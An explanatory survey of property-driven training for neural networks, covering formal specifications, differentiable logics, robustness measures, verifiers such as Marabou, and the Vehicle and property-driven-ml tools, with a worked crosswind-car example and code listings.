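# Software tools for training neural networks against formal specifications

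## What does it mean to train a network against a specification?

Property-driven training uses a formal specification as well as data to train a neural network. A specification, or property, is a precise logical statement of what the network must do, for example that it still labels a slightly altered picture of a shoe "shoe". An engineer writes the statement as a formula, and software turns the formula into a penalty that training tries to reduce. The method matters most where certain mistakes are unacceptable, as in aircraft control. Engineers in such fields want to check the trained network with a verifier, a program that tries either to prove that the network satisfies a property for every input in a region or to find a counterexample.

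Here, a neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after another simple operation. Training sets the weights using examples that pair an input x with the desired output y. The ordinary measure of error on these examples is the prediction loss, a number that grows as f(x) gets further from y. Gradient descent calculates the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats.

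The prediction loss depends only on the examples. A specification covers inputs that nobody has collected, and it usually has the form

for all x, P(x) → Q(f(x))

where the arrow means "implies". P is the precondition, which picks out the inputs that the requirement is about. Q is the postcondition, which states what the output must satisfy on those inputs. Where P is false, the formula asks nothing of the network.

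### An example from aviation

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which researchers experimentally compressed into neural networks. The networks receive the distance to another aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles that describe its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. They return a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Lower scores indicate better advice.

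Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, use the second of the benchmark's ten properties as their representative example. Its precondition is that the intruder is distant and much slower than the network's own aircraft. Its postcondition is that "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score. The highest score marks the worst of the five options, so the network must not rank "no need to manoeuvre" last when there is hardly any danger. Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. *The Vehicle Tutorial* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2023) uses this property to introduce Vehicle, a language for writing such specifications.

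Neither property specifies which way to turn. Flinkow and colleagues regard this as typical of controllers, where engineers want to rule out unsafe actions and otherwise leave the network some freedom. Training therefore still needs data, because a network that returned the same five scores for every input, with "clear of conflict" always in the middle, would satisfy both properties but be useless.

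### Why the data are not enough

A network can be accurate on its examples and still fail to meet such requirements. The best-studied evidence concerns robustness to small changes in an image. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a perturbation too slight to change what a person sees can change the label that an accurate network assigns. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a chapter of the online tutorial for the tool Vehicle, gives an example in which a network classifies an altered image of a handwritten 0 as a 5 with high confidence. High accuracy on a test set does not rule out such errors, because the test set is finite and does not contain the altered image.

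The requirement fits the form P → Q. With pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the epsilon-cube around an image is the set of inputs that differ from it by at most a chosen number epsilon in each pixel. The precondition P is that x lies in the cube and is a valid image, and the postcondition Q is that the correct label still has the highest score. The cube contains infinitely many images (at least in the idealised arithmetic that verifiers use), so testing cannot prove that the requirement holds.

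For Vehicle's *Property-Driven Training*, a later chapter, the developers ran a verifier on an ordinarily trained network for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. They checked the cube around each of 500 images, then repeated this with larger cubes. The property held for 413 images (82.6%) at the smallest size, but for only 29.8%, 3.8% and finally 0% as the cubes grew. Some decline was inevitable, since each larger cube contains the smaller one and can only add violations. But such a fast decline is a problem because a property that holds only within a tiny cube protects against very little.

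*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result with epsilon set at 0.1, a tenth of the full brightness range. An ordinarily trained Fashion-MNIST network satisfied the property for 1.5% of 200 test images, and a network for German traffic signs did so for 0.5%. Slightly larger networks of the same design, trained in the same way, correctly labelled 88.2% of the clothing images and 92.4% of the traffic signs, so poor training did not cause the low rates.

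Images are perhaps an unfair test, since a picture has hundreds of pixels and an adversary may change them all. Controllers have far fewer inputs, and their results are more mixed. Flinkow and colleagues trained a network to steer a small gliding drone along a straight path by shifting its centre of mass. The network had six inputs, and its typical error was about 3% of the output's range. One requirement was that the drone should pitch down whenever it is far above the path, and the network met it at 96.9% of randomly chosen inputs. Another was that the drone should pitch up when it is just above the path, moving fast and already pitching down quickly. The network violated this requirement at every input sampled, which is unlikely to be chance. Either the data contain few such states, or the recorded commands in those states contradict the requirement, in which case the network must fit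 the data less closely to satisfy it.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues point out in *Vehicle* that ordinary software is usually at least roughly correct by the time anyone tries to verify it, whereas neural networks often struggle to learn a property from data alone. Vehicle's *Introduction* goes further, claiming that in all realistic scenarios even accurate networks need property-driven training to comply. This claim is sweeping, but none of the networks described above is a counterexample.

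### Testing, attacking and verifying

The drone's 96.9% came from random sampling, and the Fashion-MNIST figures came from a verifier. These are very different kinds of evidence, and comparing them causes much confusion in this field. Casadio and colleagues proposed three measures to distinguish them, and later work uses these measures alongside plain accuracy.

Let T be the test set. For each test input, let R be the region that the precondition describes around it, such as its epsilon-cube. Square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, and each measure is an average over T:

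- Prediction accuracy (PAcc) is the average of [f(x) = y], the share of test inputs that the network predicts correctly. It does not involve the specification at all.
- Constraint accuracy (CAcc) is the average of [Q(f(x′))], where x′ is a point drawn at random from R. It estimates how often an ordinary user would meet a violation.
- Constraint security (CSec) has the same formula, but x′ is now the point that an attack returns after searching R for a violation. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient and returns to the allowed region after each step.
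- Verified constraint satisfaction (CSat) is the average of [for all x′ in R, Q(f(x′))], as far as a verifier can prove it.

The 2019 paper on DL2, an early tool of this kind, used the term "constraint accuracy" for what is now called constraint security.

Whether a network looks safe can depend on the measure used. Flinkow and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on the handwritten digits of MNIST, then tested whether every output stayed within 0.05 of its original value when each pixel changed by up to 0.3. Prediction accuracy was 99.3%. Constraint accuracy, measured by random sampling, was 85.6%, but constraint security, measured by attack, was only 0.49%. The attack found a violation around nearly every digit, while random sampling mostly missed them. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and in so many dimensions the violating points can fill a tiny part of the space and still lie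 close to every image. Casadio and colleagues measured constraint accuracies of 100% and over 98% for two robustness properties, but considered these figures too flattering to discuss in detail.

Constraint security is a harder test, but it too errs on the side of optimism. If a property holds at every point of a region, no attack can find a violation there, so every case that counts towards CSat also counts towards CSec. But an attack can also fail in a region that contains violations, because it started in the wrong place or followed a gradient that didn't lead to one. On the same cases, CSec can therefore never be lower than CSat, and it may be much higher. No such ordering holds between CSec and CAcc, since a random sample can hit a violation that the attack missed.

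*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) measures the error on Fashion-MNIST, where the network was required not to confuse clothing with footwear. Around a picture of a shirt, for example, the score for "shirt" must exceed the score for every kind of shoe, and vice versa. For ordinarily trained networks, the attack found no violation in 35.8% of cases on average, but the verifier proved the property in only 19.0% and found counterexamples in nearly all the rest. The paper also reports that the gap is typically very large in networks trained against the specification, where one would most like to trust the attack, which takes less computation.

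CSat, by contrast, can understate how often a network meets its specification, because the verifier may run out of time before it resolves a case. Verification is NP-complete, and in practice the time it takes can rise steeply as networks grow. Casadio and colleagues cut the first layer of their networks from 100 units to 30 to make verification manageable. In the 2026 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues stopped the verifier after 30 seconds and counted unresolved cases separately as "unknown". For the clothing and footwear requirement, these came to 1.8%, so the true share of satisfied cases lies between 19.0% and 20.8%. When the unknown share is large, a low CSat may reflect a slow verifier as much as a bad network, so a reader needs both the CSat and the unknown share.

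Some properties, such as those of ACAS Xu, do not refer to any particular data point, so there are no per-example results to average over a test set. Each covers a fixed input region, and the verifier either proves the property for the network, refutes it or runs out of time.

### Training, verifying and retraining

In practice, engineers combine these checks in a loop, which Casadio and colleagues call the continuous verification cycle. The engineer trains a network and passes it to the verifier with the specification. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the engineer retrains the network with a logical loss added to the prediction loss. The logical loss is a number that gets lower as the network comes closer to satisfying the formula, and the rule that turns formulas into such numbers is called a differentiable logic. During retraining, the software searches the region R for inputs where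 the logical loss is high and adjusts the weights to reduce it there. Then the verifier runs again.

The verifier is run a second time after training because training with a logical loss does not guarantee that the network will satisfy the specification. Daggitt and colleagues describe how to get such a guarantee as an open problem. Within the loop, constraint security takes little enough compute to guide the choice of training settings, but the verifier provides the final check.

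The cycle works as intended only if training and verification concern the same requirement. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the default practice is to write the specification separately for each tool and judge informally that the versions agree. Vehicle and similar tools instead derive both the logical loss and the verifier's input from one formula. Informal judgment is risky because requirements that sound alike in English can differ greatly. For example, "the scores hardly change" and "the label does not change" can both be called robustness, but the Fashion-MNIST network that Casadio and colleagues trained for the first satisfied it in the regions around 65.8% of test images and satisfied the second in the regions around only 2.0%.

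The formula to be verified is not always the best one to train on. When the same team trained a network on a stricter requirement, which limits the change in the scores in proportion to the change in the image, the share of images on which the scores hardly change rose from 65.8% to 100%. Using a single formula prevents translation mistakes, but an engineer can still choose to train on a stronger formula that implies it.

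### A short history

In *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022) trace the idea of putting logical knowledge into neural networks back to KBANN, a 1989 system that built a network's structure directly from hand-written rules. The present line of work began when researchers moved the logic into the loss function. In 2018 Jingyi Xu and colleagues published the semantic loss, which did this for propositional logic, where statements are built from "and", "or" and "not" without "for all". In 2019 DL2, by Marc Fischer and colleagues, extended the idea to part of first-order logic, which does have "for all". Casadio and colleagues, in a study published in conference form in 2022, treated robustness as one verification property among others and showed that familiar training methods had optimized for different versions of robustness. The framework that Flinkow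 and colleagues released in 2025 accepts preconditions that set separate bounds for each input, and lets the user choose among several differentiable logics for the postcondition. In 2026 Flinkow and colleagues used it to compare a new logic with six earlier ones, and tested the trained networks with both a verifier and an attack.

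## What must a framework provide?

The cycle of training, verifying and retraining uses several programs that different communities built for different purposes. A framework for property-driven training has to connect these programs. It needs nine functions, each of which addresses a failure that researchers have met or can expect to meet without it.

### One requirement in three languages

Developing a neural controller may involve three programs. A machine-learning library trains the controller and needs a loss function. A verifier checks it and needs a list of inequalities. An interactive theorem prover lets a person reason about the system around the network by building a proof, and the computer checks every step. The prover needs a statement in its own logical language.

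In *Vehicle*, Daggitt and colleagues use the example of a network that keeps a simulated car on a straight road in a crosswind. The network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's position across the road, and returns a change in sideways velocity. For the theorem prover, the requirement is that whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the output plus twice the current reading minus the previous one must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. The verifier works with the network's scaled inputs, where −4 to 4 metres becomes 0 to 1, so the limits of 3.25 metres on either side become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Because a verifier looks for counterexamples, the output condition must also be negated and split into two queries. The output plus 16 times the scaled current reading minus 8 times the scaled previous one is at least 5.25 in one query and at most 2.75 in the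 other. Training uses a third version, written in Python, that returns a number.

An engineer who writes all three by hand can only judge informally whether they agree, and mistakes are easy to make. In a worked example for the second ACAS Xu property, Flinkow and colleagues state that the intruder flies at no more than 60 feet per second. They then convert the precondition into a hyper-rectangle, a region with a constant lower and upper bound for each input, but use 60 as the lower bound. Training on the printed region would cover intruders flying at 60 feet per second or faster, whereas the property concerns those flying at 60 or slower. The mistake did no harm because the team trained no ACAS Xu network, but five authors missed it in a precondition with only three inequalities.

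Other mismatches are deliberate. Checking that the correct label has the highest score means finding the position of the largest number, an operation that isn't differentiable, so DL2's developers trained on a substitute requirement that the correct label's probability exceed 0.52. Casadio and colleagues point out that the substitute implies the original only for thresholds above 0.5, because below that another label can still have a higher probability. They also found that a Fashion-MNIST network trained on the substitute kept its scores nearly constant under small perturbations for only 1% of test images, compared with 65.8% for the network trained for that purpose.

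In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) attribute such discrepancies to training and verification having developed separately, each with its own version of the property and no formal connection between the versions. They propose stating the property in a single language that a compiler translates for both training and verification.

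Comparing versions of a specification by eye is hard partly because of VNN-LIB, the standard input format for verifiers. It offered no way to define a term once and reuse it, so a one-line robustness formula for an image grew to a couple of thousand lines. Users also had to negate "for all" statements by hand. The format had no formally defined syntax or meaning, and it relied on a second format, ONNX, to describe the network. ONNX's documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) has since given VNN-LIB a formal syntax, a type system and a semantics. Without a defined meaning for the target format, nobody can prove that a compiler preserves the meaning of a formula it translates.

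When a framework compiles everything from one specification, users must trust the compiler instead of the engineer. Vehicle's developers have used the theorem prover Agda to prove that the loss function and verifier queries Vehicle generates are equivalent "in some general sense". The proof did not cover the export to theorem provers.

In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) reject doing everything inside a theorem prover as impractical, although it would remove much of the translation. They count 3,500 operators in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, whereas earlier attempts to represent trained networks in theorem provers supported three. They also know of no theorem prover that connects to a library capable of training the network. Cordeiro and colleagues consider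 one all-purpose language the ideal, but they too regard a compiler that calls existing tools as the realistic short-term goal.

If a single specification is wrong, every tool receives the same mistake. People who know the problem must be able to read the specification, so the language should use the problem's units. A road engineer can judge whether 3.25 metres is sensible, which hardly anyone could do if the value were written as 0.90625.

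### Changing the logic or the library

A framework should also let users switch between differentiable logics without rewriting the specification. These logics differ even in which numbers stand for "true". In DL2 it is 0, and larger numbers are worse. In fuzzy logics it is 1, and 0 stands for "false". In Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which Flinkow and colleagues tested in 2026, any number up to and including 0 counts as true. An engineer who writes the loss directly as arithmetic must therefore rewrite it to try another logic. Trying several is worthwhile because researchers have proved that no differentiable logic can have all the desirable properties at once. In the 2025 framework of Flinkow and colleagues, the user writes comparisons, "and" and "or" in a neutral form and chooses the logic separately.

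The library a framework uses for training can also change. Vehicle's developers described training networks with TensorFlow in 2023 and 2025, and with PyTorch in 2026. A specification that contained TensorFlow code would have needed rewriting.

### Regions, search and balance

Epsilon-cubes suit images, because a slightly altered image is still an image, but they suit text badly. A network receives a sentence as a list of numbers, and a nearby list may not correspond to any sentence. *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (2022) reports that cubes around test sentences could be verified only up to an epsilon of 0.001, while the closest points in the data set were 0.05 apart. The verified cubes were therefore unlikely to contain any real sentence except the original, so the guarantee had little practical use.

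Controllers also need other regions, because speeds, distances and angles each have their own limits, and a requirement on them need not refer to a data point, as in ACAS Xu. Hyper-rectangles can express such requirements by setting constant bounds on each variable. They cannot express the original requirements for the gliding drone, where the bounds on one coordinate of its position depend on the other.

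Training can visit only finitely many points in any region, so the software has to search for points where the network fails. Casadio and colleagues instead tried adding randomly altered images to the training data, which takes less computation. To their surprise, the resulting networks did worse under attack than networks with ordinary training. A search that follows the gradient does better but depends heavily on good settings. Flinkow and colleagues therefore use AutoPGD, a variant of projected gradient descent with fewer settings for the user to choose.

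The same weights must also fit both the requirement and the data, so improving one can worsen the other. In the MNIST experiment of Flinkow and colleagues, DL2 raised constraint security from under 1% to 92.4% and lowered prediction accuracy by about 2 percentage points. A fuzzy logic achieved almost the same constraint security, 92.2%, but lowered accuracy by 13 points. A framework therefore needs a way to balance the data loss against the constraint loss, and Flinkow and colleagues automate this balancing.

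The weight on the logical loss is meaningful only if that loss measures the requirement alone. Suppose a robustness formula compares the network's output with the correct label instead of with its output on the unaltered image. The logical loss then penalises a network that is perfectly stable but wrong. Casadio and colleagues object that such a loss mixes accuracy with robustness, so its weight no longer shows how much the engineer values robustness.

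### Measuring without the training loss

*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) explains why the logical loss calculated during training can't be used to judge whether training has succeeded. DL2's developers proved that its loss is exactly 0 if and only if the network satisfies the formula. In practice the loss is never exactly 0, and the theorem gives no meaning to a loss of 0.01. Capucci and colleagues prove that intermediate values do have a logical meaning in quantitative linear logic (QLL), but only for formulas without "for all", which is the part of a specification that makes it hard to check.

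An attack is a better measure, though it can share the weakness of the loss that guides it. Flinkow and colleagues used four fuzzy logics to train MNIST networks to rank the correct label highest within cubes of epsilon 0.2. The attack found no violation in 92% to 95% of cases, depending on the logic. The verifier proved the property in none and left at most 0.5% of cases unresolved on average, so nearly all the cases that passed the attack contained violations. They suggest that the attack missed these because, in fuzzy logics and DL2, the gradient vanishes wherever the formula already holds, so the search has no direction to follow towards a nearby violation. Training that relies on the same search can miss the same points. A framework should therefore evaluate the original true-or-false formula and test it with a method that does not depend on the training loss, ideally a verifier.

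Capucci and colleagues object to a true-or-false verdict because two networks that behave almost identically can fall on opposite sides of the limit. That is a fair reason to report how large the violations are. A low loss is still not enough to justify accepting a controller, especially since Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proven bound connecting QLL's loss with satisfaction of the formula.

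### Verifiers, proofs and error messages

A verifier checks properties of the network, but the engineer usually cares about the whole system. For the car, the engineer wants to know whether it ever leaves the road, over any number of steps, if the wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. Daggitt and colleagues split the proof in two. They use the theorem prover to show that every controller that meets the output requirement keeps the car on the road, and the verifier to show that this network meets the requirement. They know of only one earlier attempt of this kind, in which researchers had to join the two halves of the proof with pen and paper.

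The framework must also invalidate this connection if someone retrains the network after verification, because the old result no longer applies. Vehicle therefore stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the network file, and the theorem prover rejects the proof if the file has changed.

To connect to verifiers, a framework must do more than produce the right file format. A requirement may involve one network that feeds another, which VNN-LIB did not support directly. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes how CAISAR, another specification tool, works around this by building a new network that contains both originals and part of the specification. How much of the specification to move into the network remains an open question, because features that make a specification convenient to write can make it harder to verify. Verifiers also have bugs and rounding errors. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic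 Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) therefore calls for proof certificates, which record a verifier's reasoning so that a much simpler program can check it. Researchers have built such a checker for the verifier Marabou and proved the checker correct.

Finally, a good specification language can express more than the verifiers can handle, so a framework must reject some valid specifications. Marabou, for example, accepts only linear constraints, which rules out multiplying two inputs. It also cannot handle formulas that alternate "for all" and "there exists". Some of Vehicle's example specifications run to more than 300 lines, and a rejection without an explanation would leave the engineer to search them all. *Compiling higher order specifications to SMT solvers* (2023) calls for an error message that connects the reason for the rejection to the text the user wrote. Vehicle produces one by checking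 the specification a second time under rules that track where the unsupported part enters.

### Who names these needs

Three publications state general needs or design aims, which only partly overlap. Daggitt and colleagues opened their 2023 tutorial paper with four requirements: a specification written once for both training and verification, independence from any training platform, properties stated in terms of the problem instead of the network's inputs, and export to theorem provers. Cordeiro and colleagues list five features: rigorous semantics, handling of the embedding gap between real-world units and the network's numbers, handling of the implementation gap, proof certificates, and training integrated with verification. No tool they examined had all five. Flinkow and colleagues started from training and designed their framework around flexible regions, a free choice of logic, a strong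 search, automatic balancing, and separate measures of success.

The first two lists both include a single specification, the use of the problem's units and the need to connect network proofs with larger ones. This agreement is weaker evidence because Daggitt and Komendantskaya co-wrote both lists, and Komendantskaya also co-wrote the Flinkow paper. But the Cordeiro paper's eleven authors include developers of Marabou and CAISAR, so people outside Vehicle's team share the complaints about specification formats. Only Flinkow and colleagues treat regions, search, balance and measurement as design aims, probably because these problems become pressing only during training. None of the three lists includes error messages.

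The table leaves out the implementation gap, which is the difference between the exact arithmetic that most verifiers assume and the rounded arithmetic that a running network uses. Researchers have used this gap to find violations in networks that a verifier had passed. It affects verified networks regardless of how they were trained, and a training framework cannot remove it alone.

| Function | Question to ask of a tool | Who names the need |
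|---|---|---|
| 1. Single specification | Does one text produce both the training loss and the verifier's input? | Daggitt and colleagues (2023); Cordeiro and colleagues |
| 2. Units of the problem | Can the engineer write in metres and leave the scaling to the compiler? | Daggitt and colleagues (2023); Cordeiro and colleagues |
| 3. Independence | Can the user change the logic or the library without rewriting the specification? | Daggitt and colleagues (2023) for the library; Flinkow and colleagues (2025) for the logic |
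| 4. Flexible regions | Can each input have its own bounds, with or without a data point? | Flinkow and colleagues (2025) |
| 5. Search | Does training look for violations inside the region? | Flinkow and colleagues (2025) |
| 6. Balance | Can the user control or automate the weight of data against requirement? | Flinkow and colleagues (2025) |
| 7. Separate measurement | Does the evaluation use the true-or-false formula instead of the loss? | Flinkow and colleagues (2025) |
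| 8. Links to verifiers and proof tools | Can a verifier check the result, and a theorem prover use it? | Daggitt and colleagues (2023); Cordeiro and colleagues |
| 9. Error messages | Does a rejection identify the unsupported part and the reason? | *Compiling higher order specifications to SMT solvers* |

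## How are requirements written down?

Existing tools offer two main ways to write a requirement. In Vehicle, the engineer writes it in a separate typed language, and a compiler translates it for the other tools. In property-driven-ml, the Python library that Flinkow and colleagues released with their 2025 framework, the engineer writes a Python class that returns a formula. The example of the car in a crosswind is small enough to write both ways.

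### From the road to the controller

The car travels along a straight road 6 metres wide, so it is on the road as long as its position is between −3 and 3 metres from the centre line. At each time step the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the car then moves sideways by its sideways velocity plus the wind speed. The car adds the controller's output to its sideways velocity. The sensor is off by at most 0.25, and we write x for its current reading and y for the previous one. Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Moore posed a problem of this kind in 1990 for a conventional program. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network.

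The system requirement is that the car never leaves the road. That is a statement about the car, so the engineer has to find a requirement on the controller that is strong enough to imply it. Daggitt and colleagues use this one: whenever x and y both lie within ±3.25,

|controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

The limits of 3.25 and 1.25 both follow from the model. A car on the road is at most 3 metres from the centre, so the sensor reads at most 3.25. Between the two readings, the car moved by about x − y. If nothing changed, it would move by the same amount again and arrive at 2x − y. The controller's output shifts this forecast, and the shifted forecast must be within 1.25 metres of the centre to meet the requirement.

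The forecast can be off by up to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 because of sensor errors, since it uses the current reading twice and the previous reading once. The wind can also change by 1 before the car moves. The car therefore ends up less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre. It is still on the road, the next reading again lies within ±3.25, and the same argument applies to the next step. A car that starts at rest in the middle of the road in still air therefore never leaves the road. Daggitt and colleagues prove this by induction in the theorem prover Agda. The margins add up to exactly half the width of the road, so the argument would fail with a weaker controller requirement.

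A one-line program that returned y − 2x would satisfy the requirement, and Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy, but it illustrates a guarantee with no time limit. They point out in their 2026 paper that tools that automatically analyse a network and its surroundings together, usually for a fixed number of steps, could not prove this theorem. The researchers proved it in four theorem provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra), then used the same approach in Rocq for a medical device that they modelled with differential equations.

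### From metres to the network's numbers

Before a reading reaches the network, the software rescales it from metres to a number between 0 and 1 by the formula (x + 4)/8. In Vehicle the engineer writes this step into the specification. With shorter names than in the original, it looks like this:

```
@network
controller : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

scale : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [2]
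scale r = [(r ! 0 + 4) / 8, (r ! 1 + 4) / 8]

near : Tensor Real [2] -> Bool
near r = -3.25 <= r ! 0 <= 3.25 and -3.25 <= r ! 1 <= 3.25

steersBack : Tensor Real [2] -> Bool
steersBack r = -1.25 < controller (scale r) ! 0 + 2 * (r ! 0) - (r ! 1) < 1.25

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall r . near r => steersBack r
```

A tensor is an array of numbers with a fixed size, and `r ! 0` is the first entry of `r`, here the current reading. The precondition is `near` and the postcondition is `steersBack`. The `@network` line gives only the type of the network (two numbers in, one out), and the engineer supplies the trained network when running the compiler. The `@dataset` and `@parameter` declarations work the same way for outside data and for values that the engineer may not know yet. A robustness specification for images could use `@dataset` for the test images and `@parameter` for epsilon.

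Only `scale` uses the network's scaled inputs, so the compiler has to rewrite the rest of the specification in terms of them to produce a query for the verifier. It writes the scaled readings as x₀ = (x + 4)/8 and x₁ = (y + 4)/8. The limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Solving for the readings gives x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4, so 2x − y becomes 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. Moving the 4 to the other side changes the limits from −1.25 and 1.25 to 2.75 and 5.25, the thresholds in the two verifier queries. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the compiler converts it back into metres.

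This difference between metres and the network's numbers is the embedding gap. Daggitt and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about one with proofs about the other. They divide the whole proof into three lemmas to show where the connection is missing. Let Ψ be the requirement on the system, Φ the requirement on the controller in metres, and Ξ the requirement on the network in scaled numbers. Let s(h) be the system with controller h, e the function that scales the inputs, and u the function that converts the output back (for the car, u leaves the output unchanged).

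1. For every controller h, if Φ(h) holds, then Ψ(s(h)) holds.
2. For every network g, if Ξ(g) holds, then Φ holds for the controller that applies e, then g, then u.
3. Ξ(f) holds for the trained network f.

Together these three lemmas prove Ψ for the system that contains f. The first is the argument about forecasts and margins, which suits a theorem prover. The third suits a verifier. The second is only the algebra of rescaling here, but neither kind of tool handles it well in general. Verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary computation in e and u, or about inputs that are categories instead of numbers. In a theorem prover, the engineer would have to write out Ξ by hand, and for an image Ξ can involve tens of thousands of inputs. Vehicle instead generates Ξ from Φ and e.

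For the car, this is easy because each reading corresponds to one network input. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) gives a small example where it is harder. The specification requires two quantities, a₀ and a₁, to be positive, but the network receives their sum, x₀, and their difference, x₁. VNN-LIB, the verifiers' input format, allows variables only for the network's inputs and outputs, so the compiler must eliminate a₀ and a₁. It solves x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁ for them, then requires (x₀ + x₁)/2 and (x₀ − x₁)/2 to be positive.

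The time the standard method takes to solve such equations grows with the cube of their number. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the cube is about 480 million. The compiler avoids most of this work by substituting whole tensors at once where it can. On a laptop processor, it turned all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in about half a second. For robustness and monotonicity specifications, compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs, up to 6,000. Without whole-tensor substitution, robustness specifications quickly became impractical to compile, even for fairly small networks.

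Two other specification languages, DNNV and CAISAR, mostly avoid the problem, according to the same paper, by offering templates or restricting the language to what the verifier already accepts, so an engineer cannot in general include the scaling step. Another limit of these languages, according to the paper, is that a specification can apply only one network, and only once. However, Cordeiro and colleagues describe CAISAR as able to handle several networks. It does so by merging them into one, and Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey object that the merged network is no longer the one the engineer will deploy.

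### What the type-checker does

Vehicle's language is dependently typed, which means that a type can contain values such as the size of a tensor. `Tensor Real [2]` and `Tensor Real [3]` are different types, so if someone adds a third sensor to one definition and forgets to update another, the type-checker reports the mismatch before training or verification starts. It also rejects `r ! 2` in the car specification, because the only valid positions are 0 and 1. Such mistakes are more dangerous in a specification than in an ordinary program, which may crash or visibly misbehave if an index is wrong. A specification with a wrong index can still produce a valid query, and the verifier may then prove a different property from the one intended.

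The type-checker does not check units. In the listing, `scale` takes a tensor of two real numbers and returns a tensor of two real numbers, so the specification still type-checks if the engineer forgets the scaling step. The car specification in Daggitt and colleagues' 2026 paper omits this step, which is correct for a network that takes inputs in metres. If an engineer used that specification with a network trained on inputs from 0 to 1, the verifier would examine inputs from −3.25 to 3.25, most of which are outside the training range.

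Vehicle also uses the type-checker to explain why it rejects a specification. Marabou, its default verifier, rejects any product of two variables as non-linear. Suppose an engineer defines a helper function that multiplies its two arguments, calls it once with a constant and a sensor reading, and 200 lines later calls it with two sensor readings. Only the second call is a problem, although the multiplication sign appears in the definition. To find the cause, Vehicle replaces every type in the specification with an unknown and type-checks it again under new rules for the built-in operations. These rules can treat a constant times a variable as linear and a variable times a variable as non-linear. Type-checking produces a derivation that records the justification for each step, and the compiler can follow it from the rejected property back to the call that caused the error.

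Vehicle uses the second type-check for its other targets too. For training, it separates the parts of the formula that the software can differentiate from those it can't. For export to a theorem prover, it handles a distinction that provers such as Agda make between a true-or-false value that a program can compute and a proposition that someone has to prove. A condition inside "if" must be a computable value, but a statement about all inputs of a network must be a proposition, because the prover has no access to the network. Vehicle hides this distinction, which may be unfamiliar to machine-learning engineers, so a specification may use one "not" function in both places. The type-check determines which kind each use needs, and the compiler then exports two separate functions.

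A tool may accept a specification for one purpose but reject it for another. Vehicle, for example, accepts "for all" inside the condition of an "if" when compiling for verification, but must reject it when exporting to theorem provers.

### A requirement as a Python class

In property-driven-ml, the engineer writes the requirement in Python, in two parts. The precondition is part of the data set, which supplies a lower and an upper bound for every input with each training example. An epsilon-cube takes one line, such as `EpsilonBall(dataset, eps=0.3)`. The postcondition is a class with one method, which receives the network, a data point x, a second point `x_adv` that the search found within the bounds, and the correct answer for x.

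Flinkow and colleagues illustrate this with Lipschitz robustness, which limits how fast the output may change:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The double bars stand for ordinary (Euclidean) distance, and L is a constant that the engineer chooses, which the team set to 0.3 for the gliding drone. The method runs the network on both points and measures the distance between the inputs (`diff_x`) and between the outputs (`diff_y`). It then returns a function that evaluates `LEQ(diff_y, L * diff_x)`, where LEQ means "less than or equal to", once the chosen differentiable logic supplies its own versions of LEQ, NOT, AND, OR, IMPLIES and EQUIV.

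The car requirement might look like this in the same style:

```
class SteersBack(Constraint):
    def get_constraint(self, N, x, x_adv, y_target):
        z = N(x_adv)[:, 0] + 16 * x_adv[:, 0] - 8 * x_adv[:, 1] - 4
        limit = torch.full_like(z, 1.25)
        return lambda l: l.AND(l.LEQ(-limit, z), l.LEQ(z, limit))
```

The class is shorter than the Vehicle specification, and an engineer who knows PyTorch can read it immediately. But the engineer has to do the rescaling that gives the numbers 16, 8 and 4 by hand, and put the bounds of 0.09375 and 0.90625 into the data set separately. A network that did its own scaling in its first layer would avoid this. PyTorch also checks tensor sizes only when the code runs, and it sometimes repeats the smaller tensor to fit the larger one instead of reporting an error.

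### What each style can express

The two styles have different limits, because Vehicle's come from the verifier and those of property-driven-ml come from the search for violations during training.

| The requirement contains | Vehicle, when verifying with Marabou | property-driven-ml |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bounds on each input | Yes | Yes |
| A bound on one input that depends on another | Yes, if it is linear | Not in the precondition |
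| The network's output in the precondition | Yes | No |
| Products of variables, or Euclidean distances | No | Yes, in the postcondition |
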